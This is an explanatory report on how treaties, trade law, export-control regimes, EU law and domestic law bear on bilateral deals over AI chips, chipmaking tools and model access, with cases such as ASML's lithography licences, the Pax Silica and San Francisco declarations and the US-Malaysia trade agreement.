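# Can international rules constrain bilateral deals on AI chips and model access?

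## AI chips, AI models and the layers of rules that govern them

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on products that very few companies can make. Developers train and run large models on advanced processors called AI chips. Factories make those chips with chipmaking tools, such as lithography machines. Governments restrict who may have the chips, the tools and sometimes the models. They have also begun to trade access to them through bilateral agreements or loose coalitions, most of them led by the United States.

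A government that signs such an agreement usually has existing commitments under treaties, in the World Trade Organization, in export-control groups and, for 27 countries, in the European Union (EU). Its own law constrains it too. Any of these may limit what two governments can promise each other, but they differ in how they do so and how binding they are.

### Why governments control them, and who holds the supply

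Governments justify export controls on AI chips mainly on military grounds. Kendler (2024), then the Commerce Department official in charge of export administration, told Congress in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that AI built on advanced chips can make military planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It can also help with electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. Export controls usually try to stop military uses and allow civilian ones. Kendler argued that this fails with China because its government deliberately blurs the line between its commercial and defence industries, so the US has to restrict goods that are mostly commercial. US controls also cover chipmaking tools, since a country with the right tools could make its own chips. The Chinese government describes the controls as an attempt to hold back its economy, which Kendler denied.

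The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, extends them to some computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The agency is concerned that rented chips can train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation just as purchased ones can. Most of the restrictions on China date from October 2022 and were largely intact in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

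The supply of AI chips and models is unusually concentrated. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, an analysis of the US-led chip declaration of that name, counts more than 50 points in the supply chain where a single region has over 65% of the world market. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, dominate chip design. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced logic chips, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the memory. Japan leads in ultra-pure materials and some critical machinery. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly in lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The leading developers of frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American.

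The United States can offer or withhold a great deal, but it cannot close the market alone. Kendler compared controls that other suppliers do not match to "damming half the river". Washington therefore wants allies to copy its restrictions, while the allies want chips and models, and much of the bargaining follows from this.

### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item, or to give controlled technology, to a foreign destination or person. In the United States, an exporter first checks whether the item is "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines their reach in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. They include anything in the United States and anything of US origin, wherever it is. If the item is covered, the exporter looks up its classification on a control list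 and then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Many covered items do not need a licence.

Whether advanced AI chips need a US export licence depends mainly on their destination. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exports to about 40 countries required a licence before November 2026. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A separate requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered. Suppliers need a licence to sell to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips will be used, including in a European data centre.

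The Commerce Department reviews licence applications with the Defense, Energy and State departments. They start from a published policy, which may be a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions. For instance, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. Licences are therefore discretionary and conditional, so when one government promises another that it will license chips, it is promising to use its discretion in a certain way.

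US export rules also cover technology shared inside the United States. A company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there makes a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This can happen through a conversation or a look at a screen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a deemed export?* lists universities, research institutions and the computer sector among the typical licence holders. It says the rules exempt US permanent residents and research whose results scientists ordinarily publish.

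### How US rules apply to a machine built in the Netherlands

Extraterritorial control means applying one state's export rules to goods made or held abroad because they contain that state's technology or were made with it. The United States does this in two ways.

US export rules cover foreign-made products in two ways. The first applies if controlled US parts exceed a set share of the product's value. That share is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few countries under the strictest controls, while for certain products any amount is enough. The second, the foreign direct product rule, can cover a product with no US parts. It applies if the product was made directly with specified US technology or software, or if the factory's essential equipment is itself the product of such technology. The version of this rule for advanced chips applies to every destination, and the government kept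 it when it rewrote the chip controls in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Germany can therefore need US permission.

Two of ASML's mid-range lithography machines, the NXT:1970i and the NXT:1980i, show how the content rule works. In September 2023 the Dutch government began to require licences for ASML's more advanced models, but not for these two. A month later, according to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024), the US government restricted them itself on the grounds that they contain some US parts. Under US regulations, any US content brings such a machine under US control if the buyer will use it to make advanced chips. ASML now had to deal with two licensing systems, since complying with one country's export law does not exempt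 a company from the other's. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what had become of Dutch sovereignty.

However, the same US regulation waives the zero threshold if the country that first exports the machine has put it on its own control list. The Netherlands did so in September 2024, and ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) announced that the company would apply to the Dutch government for licences from then on. The Dutch government thus regained the power to decide on each licence, but only by adopting its own control. No treaty or court had required the United States to include the exception in its rules, and it could remove it.

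### Three kinds of access to a model

"Model access" can mean ordinary use online, testing before release, or possession of the model's weights.

When someone uses a model online, the model stays on the provider's computers, and the provider can cut off access at any time. In pre-release testing, a developer lets a chosen outsider examine a model before the public can use it. The tester is often an AI security institute, a government body that checks models for dangerous abilities. It may need more than an ordinary customer gets, such as a version without the usual safeguards. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* defines weights as the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, change it or pass it on, and the developer has no practical way to take it back.

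Export law was designed for things that cross borders, so it applies far more easily to model weights than to online use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that selling computing capacity is not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user. That guidance was about computing, but its reasoning seems to apply to models that people only query. The November 2026 rule departs from that guidance for large data centres with Chinese customers. A US rule of January 2025 would have required licences for the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule deleted the entry for these weights from the control list, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records. Separate US controls on models date from June 2026. Pre-release testing falls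 between online use and the transfer of weights. Querying an unreleased model looks like online use, but a developer that explains the model's inner workings to foreign testers may be making a deemed export if the technology is on the control list.

### The layers of rules

A bilateral arrangement is any understanding between two governments, legally binding or not. Some are treaties, and others are political commitments, which the governments put in writing but do not intend to be legally enforceable.

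Multilateral rules are agreed among many states, each of which decides for itself whether to be bound. They include world trade law and the four export-control regimes, though the regimes are much weaker. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, is the regime that matters most for chips. Its members agree on common control lists, but as Kendler told Congress, participation is voluntary, decisions need unanimity, and each member applies the lists through its own law. She also acknowledged that no regime had a consensus for the US controls on advanced chips and tools for China.

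Supranational rules are made by a body whose law binds its member states and overrides their national law. The EU is the leading example, and the only one that matters much for AI chips and models.

Most of these rules take effect through domestic law. Customs and licensing officials act on statutes and regulations, so a bilateral promise changes nothing at the border until it is written into them. Domestic law can also prevent a government from keeping such a promise. According to Kendler, some countries have long had laws that bar export controls on anything outside the four regimes. Those governments could not match an American restriction on such items without first changing their laws.

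### Three meanings of "override"

People often say that one rule overrides another without saying what happens to the overridden rule. Suppose a government has promised ten others to share all its test results on AI models, and then promises an eleventh to keep some of those results secret.

The secrecy promise might be void, which means it would have no legal effect and the eleventh government could not complain if the results came out. Agreements between states are very rarely void. This happens when a treaty conflicts with one of the few norms that no agreement may depart from, such as the prohibition of genocide, and an ordinary deal over chips or models would not come close to doing that.

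Or the secrecy promise might be valid but give way where it conflicts with the commitment to share. The government would then have to share in those cases, but the secrecy promise would still apply to everything else. A conflict clause, which is a treaty provision that states which of two incompatible agreements prevails, is usually meant to produce this result. It works without complications only if the eleventh government has accepted it too, because a treaty does not normally bind governments that have not joined it.

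If the eleventh government has not accepted it, both promises stay in force. The government that made them cannot keep both. It must stop the breach and make good the harm to whichever side it fails, or face lawful countermeasures. This is the usual position in international law. A higher rule of this sort leaves the bilateral deal valid but attaches legal consequences to it, which a powerful state may decide to accept.

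### Preemption

Preemption is a stronger idea. It means that a higher authority's powers or rules displace those of a lower authority. The concept is found in two bodies of law.

In a federal system, the constitution divides power between a central government and its states or provinces. In the United States, a valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can sometimes bar the states from regulating a subject at all. In the EU, national courts must set aside national law that conflicts with EU law. The EU also has fields of exclusive competence, in which only the EU may legislate or make binding agreements unless it authorises its member states to do so. If a member state acts in one of these fields without authorisation, its measure can be invalid even without a conflict with EU law, because the state had no power to act.

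General international law has no full equivalent of preemption. Federal states and the EU have legislatures and courts whose authority their members have accepted in advance, but the world's states have no common legislature. A treaty binds those that consent to it, most treaties have equal rank, and an international court can usually hear a dispute only if the states concerned have agreed to let it. Even the norms that make a treaty void apply to a particular agreement and do not remove a state's authority over the whole subject. Saying that a multilateral agreement "preempts" a bilateral chip deal is therefore mostly figurative, except where an EU member state has signed the deal and the higher rule is EU law.

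### The example deal

The following agreement between an EU member state and the United States is invented. It combines promises about chips, tools, models and intelligence so that every layer of rules applies to it.

1. The United States will license 100,000 advanced AI chips a year for the member state.
2. The member state will match US limits on sales of chipmaking tools to China.
3. The member state's AI security institute may test US models 30 days before release and will not share the results with other states.
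4. The two governments will exchange intelligence on chip smuggling.

Clause 1 may concede less than it seems to. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists no EU member among the arms-embargoed countries and puts most EU members in a group that gets easier terms. Chips for an ordinary European buyer probably need no US licence today. If so, the clause mainly protects against a future licence requirement, such as the worldwide one that the United States adopted in January 2025 and then abandoned.

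The order of questions about the deal matters because early answers affect later ones. For example, if the deal is only a political commitment, it cannot be void as a treaty, but a government that acts on it may still break a binding rule.

1. Is the deal legally binding, in whole or in part?
2. Does it conflict with a treaty or an export-control regime?
3. Does it conflict with world trade rules?
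4. Does EU law allow a member state to make such an agreement on its own?
5. What do the EU's rules mean for chip controls in particular, and so for clause 2?
6. What can hold the United States to its side, and when does federal law override the laws of its states?
7. Who has the power to grant the access to models in clause 3, and who can withdraw it?

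## Checking whether an arrangement is legally binding

A government breaches international law if it breaks a treaty but not if it goes back on a political commitment, although it may suffer other consequences. Most recent deals on AI chips and models are political commitments, but at least one contains legally binding obligations, and a deal's title is not a reliable sign of whether it is binding.

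### The test for a treaty

Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A memorandum, a joint statement or an exchange of letters can therefore be a treaty. The United States has never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states without their signature. The Convention does not cover agreements with the EU, which is not a state, but lawyers apply the same test to them.

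When a company in Abu Dhabi buys processors from Nvidia, the deal is a contract, not a treaty, even if both governments helped arrange it. Written understandings between governments are harder to classify when they don't mention their legal status. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, has decided several such cases.

In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), Greece tried to sue Turkey at the ICJ based on a press communiqué. The two prime ministers had issued it after meeting in Brussels in 1975, without signing or initialling it, and it recorded their decision that the ICJ should resolve their dispute over the seabed. The judges held that a communiqué could be a treaty. Whether this one committed Turkey to go to court depended on its terms and the circumstances in which the leaders drew it up. After reviewing what each government had said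 about litigation before and after the meeting, they concluded that Turkey had not agreed to let Greece bring the case on its own.

The document in *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994) was a set of minutes that the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had signed at a meeting in Doha in 1990. Bahrain's minister told the Court that he had meant to sign a political understanding, and that under Bahrain's constitution his signature alone could not bind the country on a question of territory. The Court held that his intentions did not matter. The minutes listed commitments that the governments had accepted, rather than only recording a discussion, and so they created rights and obligations. A minister who signs specific commitments may therefore make a treaty without realizing it.

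Government lawyers try to avoid such surprises by using different words for binding and non-binding texts. British official guidance reserves "shall", "agree", "undertake" and "enter into force" for treaties. For non-binding memoranda, it recommends "will", "participants" instead of "parties", and "come into effect". The preferred wording for non-binding texts in American guidance is "should" or "intend to". "Will" is therefore risky in a deal between Britain and the United States, because American officials may read it as binding when British officials do not.

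The closing clauses are often better evidence of whether a text is binding than its verbs are. Governments rarely include provisions on entry into force, withdrawal or dispute settlement in a text they regard as purely political. In *Somalia v. Kenya* (2017), the ICJ treated a memorandum of understanding as a treaty partly because it had a clause bringing it into force on signature.

What states do after signing also helps show whether a deal is binding. The UN Charter requires states to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, and a state cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before the ICJ or any other UN body. Registration is only evidence that a deal is binding. The Secretariat does not decide whether a document is a treaty, and in *Qatar v. Bahrain* the ICJ said that registering an agreement late, or not at all, does not affect its validity. Kenya had registered its memorandum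 with Somalia, and Somalia waited almost five years to object, which weakened its argument that the text did not bind it. A government also provides evidence that a deal is binding if it sends the deal to parliament for approval as a treaty or publishes it in its treaty series.

The simplest method is to state in the text whether the arrangement is legally binding. The Declaration for the Future of the Internet, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes its principles as not legally binding. In the *FITP Declaration on Supply Chain Resilience*, from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the participants "intend" to consider a list of "non-binding practices" when they identify a major risk to supplies.

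Foreign ministries sign large numbers of memoranda that both sides normally treat as non-binding. Some scholars nevertheless doubt that governments can opt out of law so easily. Jan Klabbers argued in *The Concept of Treaty in International Law* (1996) that if states mean to commit themselves to each other, the commitment is legal, whatever they call it, but state practice is evidence against his view.

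### What follows if the text is only a political commitment

A political commitment has no legal force, so a higher treaty cannot invalidate it and the partner cannot enforce it. Nor can the partner claim compensation or take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take in response to a breach of a legal obligation. It can still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing a licence or raising a tariff that it never promised to cap, and in a dispute over chips these may hurt more than a lawsuit.

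A political commitment is also no legal defence for the acts that carry it out. Suppose a government has made a political promise to one country to stop exports of a certain machine, but has promised another country in a treaty to allow them. If it stops the exports, it breaks the treaty. When a deal is non-binding, the legal analysis therefore focuses on what each government does under the deal rather than on the deal itself.

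A public promise by a single government can sometimes bind it. In *Nuclear Tests* (1974), the ICJ held that France was bound by its public statements that it would end its atmospheric tests. The Court looked for a clear statement made with the intention of being bound, and the words "we intend to" do not easily meet that test.

### The Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations

Pax Silica is the US State Department's programme for securing the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces the text in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The signatories use the verbs "encourage", "seek", "support" and "intend". They come closest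 to a promise about chips and models when they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, but they name no quantity, date or partner. The declaration has no clause on entry into force, withdrawal or disputes. The Australian department introduces it as "an agreement to partner", but under the ICJ's test that label does not determine whether it is legally binding.

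The way governments joined also suggests that the Pax Silica declaration is political rather than legally binding. States that join a treaty usually make their consent clear, but the Elcano Royal Institute counted the Netherlands as a formal member months before the Dutch trade minister signed in June 2026. The European Commission signed for the EU the same month, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August, and 35 countries backing a separate AI Opportunity Statement about wider access to AI.

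On 15 November 2026, the seven founders and three other participants, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) carries the full text with the State Department's introduction. The signatories want to protect "sensitive technologies", which they define as goods, software, knowledge and means of production whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military advantage. This definition is wide enough to include AI chips, chipmaking tools and model weights. The signatories also name ports, energy systems and digital platforms as critical infrastructure.

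They "declare our common understanding" that protecting it is essential and call the protection "a shared endeavor", but they assign no tasks or deadlines for it. They are also "resolved to establish working groups". The State Department proposes five, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security of AI itself. According to WAM (2026), the UAE's state news agency, delegates discussed what the groups could deliver within six months. A footnote adds that for some participants the document's term "super intelligence" refers to artificial intelligence, and governments that expected a court to interpret the text would probably have agreed on a single term.

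Official and press accounts described firmer commitments than the declaration did. The State Department's introduction describes the participants as "committing to protect" the technologies together, and VOA reported that they would work together to stop theft and smuggling. These accounts are weak evidence compared with the signed text, which only describes cooperation on enforcement as important. An unnamed source quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* warned against reading too much into the pact.

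The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden had all signed the first declaration by the end of June 2026, but it is less clear whether they have signed the second. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said in mid-November that the three countries would sign it within days. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security*, citing the Financial Times, added the European Commission to the list. Later accounts still give ten signatories, including The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, published the week after the mid-November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), posted on 3 December, although its dateline is 17 November. The four are best treated as expected signatories until one of them announces a signature. Their status makes little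 difference to the legal analysis, since signing would create no obligation.

### The EU-US Joint Statement

The Joint Statement of 21 August 2025 set out a framework for trade between the EU and the United States. Shortly before it was finished, Reporter.gr's *Οι ΗΠΑ απέστειλαν κείμενο κοινής δήλωσης στην ΕΕ για την εμπορική συμφωνία* reported that it would be a political declaration of a few pages, with a road map for further negotiations, rather than a full binding agreement. The Commission had already said the same of the July understanding behind it.

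In the statement, the EU also says it "intends to purchase at least $40 billion worth of U.S. AI chips" for its computing centres. It "plans to work with" the United States on security requirements in line with American ones, to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern". In return, the United States will "endeavor to facilitate" the exports once the requirements are in place.

The $40 billion figure is probably not a commitment of the kind the ICJ found in the Doha minutes, although it resembles one. The statement uses the verb "intends" and has no treaty-style closing clauses, and both sides described it as a step towards a later agreement. The purchase itself is also uncertain, because companies and national computing centres buy most of the chips in Europe and the Commission cannot order them to choose American ones. The promise on security requirements could matter more, since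 it points towards European controls modelled on American rules.

The EU needed legislation to make its tariff cuts under the statement. In January 2026, the European Parliament suspended work on that legislation after President Trump threatened new tariffs over Greenland. The United States could complain about the delay, but it had no legal claim under a treaty.

### The technology deals and the Gulf partnerships

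In September and October 2025 the United States signed "Technology Prosperity Deals" with the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. They cover AI, quantum computing and other fields, and include cooperation between the countries' AI security or safety institutes. All three are memoranda of understanding or cooperation, worded as joint aims. The British one was to take effect alongside progress on a wider trade deal. The British government had no legal remedy when the United States suspended work on it in December 2025 to press Britain over other trade disputes, including its digital services tax and food standards.

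Allies use similar language in agreements that don't involve the United States. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* (2026) lists the two governments' "shared vision and ambition", including closer work between their AI institutes. The governments present the partnership as building on a 1994 science and technology agreement. That agreement supplies the legal basis, and the governments can revise the 2026 text without renegotiating the 1994 agreement.

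The partnerships with Gulf states combine a loose understanding between governments with enforceable terms for companies. The United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership in May 2025, with plans for a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership that November. The chips are exported under US licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Unlike a political understanding between the governments, those conditions are binding under US law. The work with the UAE was still under way in June 2026, when Helberg spoke of it at a Pax Silica event covered in The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

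### The binding contrast: the US-Malaysia agreement

The United States and Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 26 October 2025. It is written like a treaty, with numbered articles, "Parties", and clauses on entry into force and termination. Malaysia accepted duties to align with US export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them, for example by supplying items that US exporters are barred from supplying.

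Under another article, if Washington restricts imports of a product from a third country for reasons of economic or national security, it "intends to notify" Malaysia. Malaysia then "shall adopt or maintain a measure with equivalent restrictive effect", or agree on a timetable for one. The article therefore obliges Malaysia to act but only states what the US intends to do, and Washington will largely decide later what Malaysia's obligation requires.

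The agreement enters into force only after both governments notify each other that they have completed their domestic procedures. Until then, a signatory has only a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The governments had not exchanged these notifications by February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that were Malaysia's main reason to sign. Signing also did not secure easier access to chips, since Malaysia was one of the five countries for which the United States introduced a licence requirement in November 2026.

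| Arrangement | Parties | Subject | Binding? | Exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration (December 2025) | 7 governments at first, about 26 signatories by November 2026, including the EU | AI supply chains, investment security, access for trusted partners | No | None; a participant can stop at any time |
| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | 10 Pax Silica participants | Protection of sensitive technologies and infrastructure; working groups | No | None; a participant can stop at any time |
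| EU-US Joint Statement (August 2025) | EU and US | Tariffs, at least $40 billion of AI chips, security requirements | No | No legal duty to continue |
| Technology Prosperity Deals (September and October 2025) | US with the UK, Japan and South Korea separately | Cooperation on AI, quantum computing and other technologies | No | No legal duty to continue; the US suspended work with the UK in December 2025 |
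| Gulf AI partnerships (May and November 2025) | US with the UAE and Saudi Arabia separately | Data centres and access to AI chips | Apparently not between the governments; licence conditions bind the companies | The US can change or revoke the licences |
| US-Malaysia Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (October 2025) | US and Malaysia | Tariffs, export controls, matching of US restrictions | Yes, once in force | Written notice; the US may also end it if Malaysia makes a trade deal that threatens essential US interests |

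### How hard a non-binding deal is to leave

One view is that texts like Pax Silica are harmless because they change nothing. Elcano called the founding declaration a declaration of intent that neither created nor dismantled any instrument. The signatories' behaviour gives this view some support. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that the Dutch government joined in the same week that it was lobbying against a bill to let the United States block some of ASML's sales to China. Days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with China on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister spoke in favour of practical cooperation with Beijing. Kazakhstan belongs both to Pax Silica and to a rival organisation that China launched in July 2026. None of these governments seems to have thought that signing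 ruled out its other options.

The opposing view is that a government can be legally free to leave an arrangement but unable to do so in practice. Elcano calls the text non-binding but argues that Pax Silica divides countries into allies, which help build the supply chain, and clients, which only buy from it. Allies would be supplied first in a shortage, and a government that left would risk waiting longer for chips. The UAE Embassy in Washington has written that the country's institutions and infrastructure "are built around this partnership". A state that has built data centres for American chips and planned its power supply around them cannot easily switch to another supplier.

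Of the three ties usually mentioned (membership, money and supply), money is so far the weakest. The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The department invited bids for a cargo-checking system of up to $50 million, starting in Panama, but the public grant listing showed total funding of $0. Membership matters more as a way into other deals. The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* describes Pax Silica as a framework that gives governments political permission to negotiate concrete purchase and investment arrangements. Those later contracts may well be binding.

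Dependence on supply creates the strongest pressure to keep to an arrangement, but that pressure is unequal. The United States could suspend the British technology deal with little harm to itself, whereas a partner that depends on American chips has much more to lose. Tariffs can create similar pressure. South Korea's $350 billion investment memorandum with the United States, which is separate from its technology deal, is non-binding by its own terms. Even so, in January 2026 Trump threatened to raise tariffs on South Korean goods from 15% to 25% because the country's legislature had not passed the law needed to implement the wider trade deal.

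The first view is therefore right about the law, but it does not follow that the texts are harmless. A partner stays in the arrangement because it depends on the supplier, and that dependence existed before the declaration and would outlast it. No treaty provision or court ruling on the declaration can remove it. However, treaties can cover, and courts can review, the legal acts that follow from a declaration, such as an export ban, a licence condition, a subsidy or a purchasing contract.

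### The example deal with "shall" and with "intend to"

The four clauses of the example deal all use "will", which doesn't settle whether they are legally binding. That would depend on the rest of the document and on what the two governments did next.

If the text says the United States "shall license" the chips and the member state "shall match" the limits, and it has a clause on entry into force, the deal is a treaty and all four clauses contain obligations. Under clause 1, the member state would have a legal claim if Washington licensed only 60,000 chips in a year. It would probably have no court to take the claim to unless the deal named one, since the United States no longer accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. Clause 2 would require the member state to follow future American limits, much as Malaysia agreed to do. Clause 3 would bar it from sharing test results, even with a close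 ally. Clause 4 would require some exchange of intelligence, but the duty is so vague that a government could meet it by sharing very little.

If the deal uses "intend to", none of its four clauses is binding. Washington can license 60,000 chips or none, and the member state can publish the test results, though its institute would then probably lose access to unreleased models. No treaty can invalidate the deal, but what the member state does under it must still comply with its other obligations. The exact figure in clause 1 leaves a small risk that a court would find a commitment despite the verb, as happened with the Doha minutes. A sentence stating that the deal creates no legal obligations would largely remove that risk.

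The two governments could also use binding verbs in some clauses and non-binding verbs in others, as the United States and Malaysia did. If clause 1 says "intends to" and clause 2 says "shall", the member state must restrict its toolmakers but has no legal right to the chips it expects in return.

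## Checking for conflict with treaties and export-control regimes

If the example deal is a treaty, the next step is to compare it with the two governments' other promises. An incompatible treaty would rarely cancel the deal, but a government that cannot keep both promises is legally responsible for the one it breaks. Export-control regimes are not treaties, so a deal that conflicts with one does not break international law. Even so, in 2008 the United States needed a regime's consent before it could carry out a bilateral agreement with India.

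### When two treaties conflict

The main rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which UNHCR reproduces in full. The United States signed it in April 1970. The U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971) contains President Nixon's request for approval, but the Senate has never approved the Convention. Its rules therefore bind the United States only where they are also customary law.

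In the simplest case, two governments sign one chip treaty in 2024 and another in 2027. Under Article 30, the later treaty prevails wherever the two are incompatible, and the rest of the earlier one stays in force. If the governments meant the later treaty to replace the earlier one, Article 59 ends the whole earlier treaty. They can also write into either treaty that the other prevails.

A conflict between two treaties is harder to resolve when their parties differ. Suppose country A makes etching machines, which carve circuits into silicon. In 2024 A promises country B, in a treaty, to approve every sale of these machines to B's state-owned chip plant until 2030. In 2026 A promises country C, in another treaty, to stop all such sales to B. When the plant orders ten machines in 2027, A cannot keep both promises.

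A must now approve the order under one treaty and refuse it under the other. Under Article 30(4), the 2024 treaty governs A's relations with B, and the 2026 treaty governs its relations with C. The later treaty does not override the earlier one, because a later treaty prevails only between governments that have joined both. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no rights or duties for a country that has not consented to it, so A and C could not remove B's right to the machines by agreement between themselves.

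If A refuses the order, it breaches its treaty with B. If the plant then has to pay €80 million more for substitutes, A owes B that amount, plus any loss from the delay that B can prove. If the sales were essential to the treaty's purpose, Article 60 also allows B to suspend or end the treaty, including B's own promises to A. If A approves the order, it breaches its treaty with C. C may find it hard to quantify the harm to its security, but it can withhold the AI chips it promised A. A cannot excuse either breach by citing the other treaty. It cannot cite its own export law either, because Article 27 rules out domestic law as a defence.

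No general rule determines which promise A must keep. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that drafted the Vienna Convention, reached this conclusion in its 2006 work on conflicting treaties. In practice, A will probably commit the breach that harms it less. If A depends on C for AI chips, it has good reason to refuse the order and compensate B, even though B's treaty came first. C normally owes B nothing, even if it knew about the earlier treaty, unless it coerced A. The three states could negotiate a better result, for example if C agreed to exempt B's existing plant or B accepted money to give up its right.

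Article 30 applies only to treaties on the same subject, and lawyers disagree about how similar the subjects must be. For example, a trade treaty and a security pact may both determine whether a machine can be shipped. The Commission thought the rule favouring the later treaty was strongest when both treaties belong to the same field and have similar aims. When they belong to different fields, it advised governments to carry out both as far as possible.

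When two treaties conflict, which one has a court also matters. In *Slivenko v. Latvia* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that an earlier treaty between Latvia and Russia could not limit Latvia's duties under the European Convention on Human Rights, and it did not have to find the earlier treaty void to do so. A court set up under a multilateral treaty will usually apply that treaty, so a government risks more by breaking a promise the court can enforce than by breaking one that only a diplomatic partner can complain about.

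### Side deals within a wider treaty

Suppose twenty governments, including A and B, agree in a treaty to report every large sale of AI chips to one another once a year. A and B then want a separate agreement. Article 41 allows one if the treaty provides for it. If the treaty neither provides for side deals nor prohibits them, A and B can still make one, provided it does not affect the other eighteen governments' rights or their performance of their duties, or undercut a provision on which the whole treaty depends. A and B also have to notify the others of what they intend to change.

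An agreement between A and B to send each other monthly reports would pass, because the other eighteen would still get their annual ones. An agreement to leave sales between A and B out of the annual reports would fail, because it would deprive the eighteen of information they were promised. The Commission noted that governments often use permitted side deals when a few of them want to do more than the rest.

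A side deal that fails this test still binds A and B to each other, but both are responsible to the other eighteen for the missing reports. If the breach is serious enough, the eighteen can agree unanimously to suspend the wider treaty in their relations with A and B, or to end it. A government particularly affected by the breach can suspend its own reports to A and B without waiting for the others.

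No treaty of this kind covers AI chips or models today, so Article 41 has little to apply to. If governments created a common regime by treaty, later bilateral deals between members would have to meet Article 41's conditions, unless a conflict clause in the treaty set stricter ones.

### Void treaties and the UN Charter

Under Article 53, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, meaning a rule from which the international community as a whole accepts no exceptions. The Commission's examples include the prohibitions of genocide, aggression, slavery, apartheid and torture. If a chip treaty conflicted with such a norm, the whole treaty would be void, because Article 44 does not let the parties keep the clauses that don't conflict. Under Article 64, a new peremptory norm also ends any existing treaty that conflicts with it, but no rule about AI is close to being accepted widely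 enough to become one.

Article 103 of the UN Charter is the closest thing in international law to a general power to override treaties. If a UN member's duties under the Charter conflict with its duties under any other international agreement, the Charter duties prevail. Charter duties include those created by binding Security Council decisions. The other agreement remains valid, but the parts that conflict do not apply.

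The Council has used its powers this way against particular countries. Since December 2017, for example, it has required all UN members to stop supplying North Korea with machinery and electrical equipment, in customs categories that include processors. If two governments signed a treaty to send AI chips there, Article 103 would prevent them from lawfully carrying it out. But UN embargoes are sometimes violated. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* counts 14 UN arms embargoes in force during 2025 and reports clear evidence of weapons reaching Libya and Yemen despite them, as well as banned exports from North Korea to Russia.

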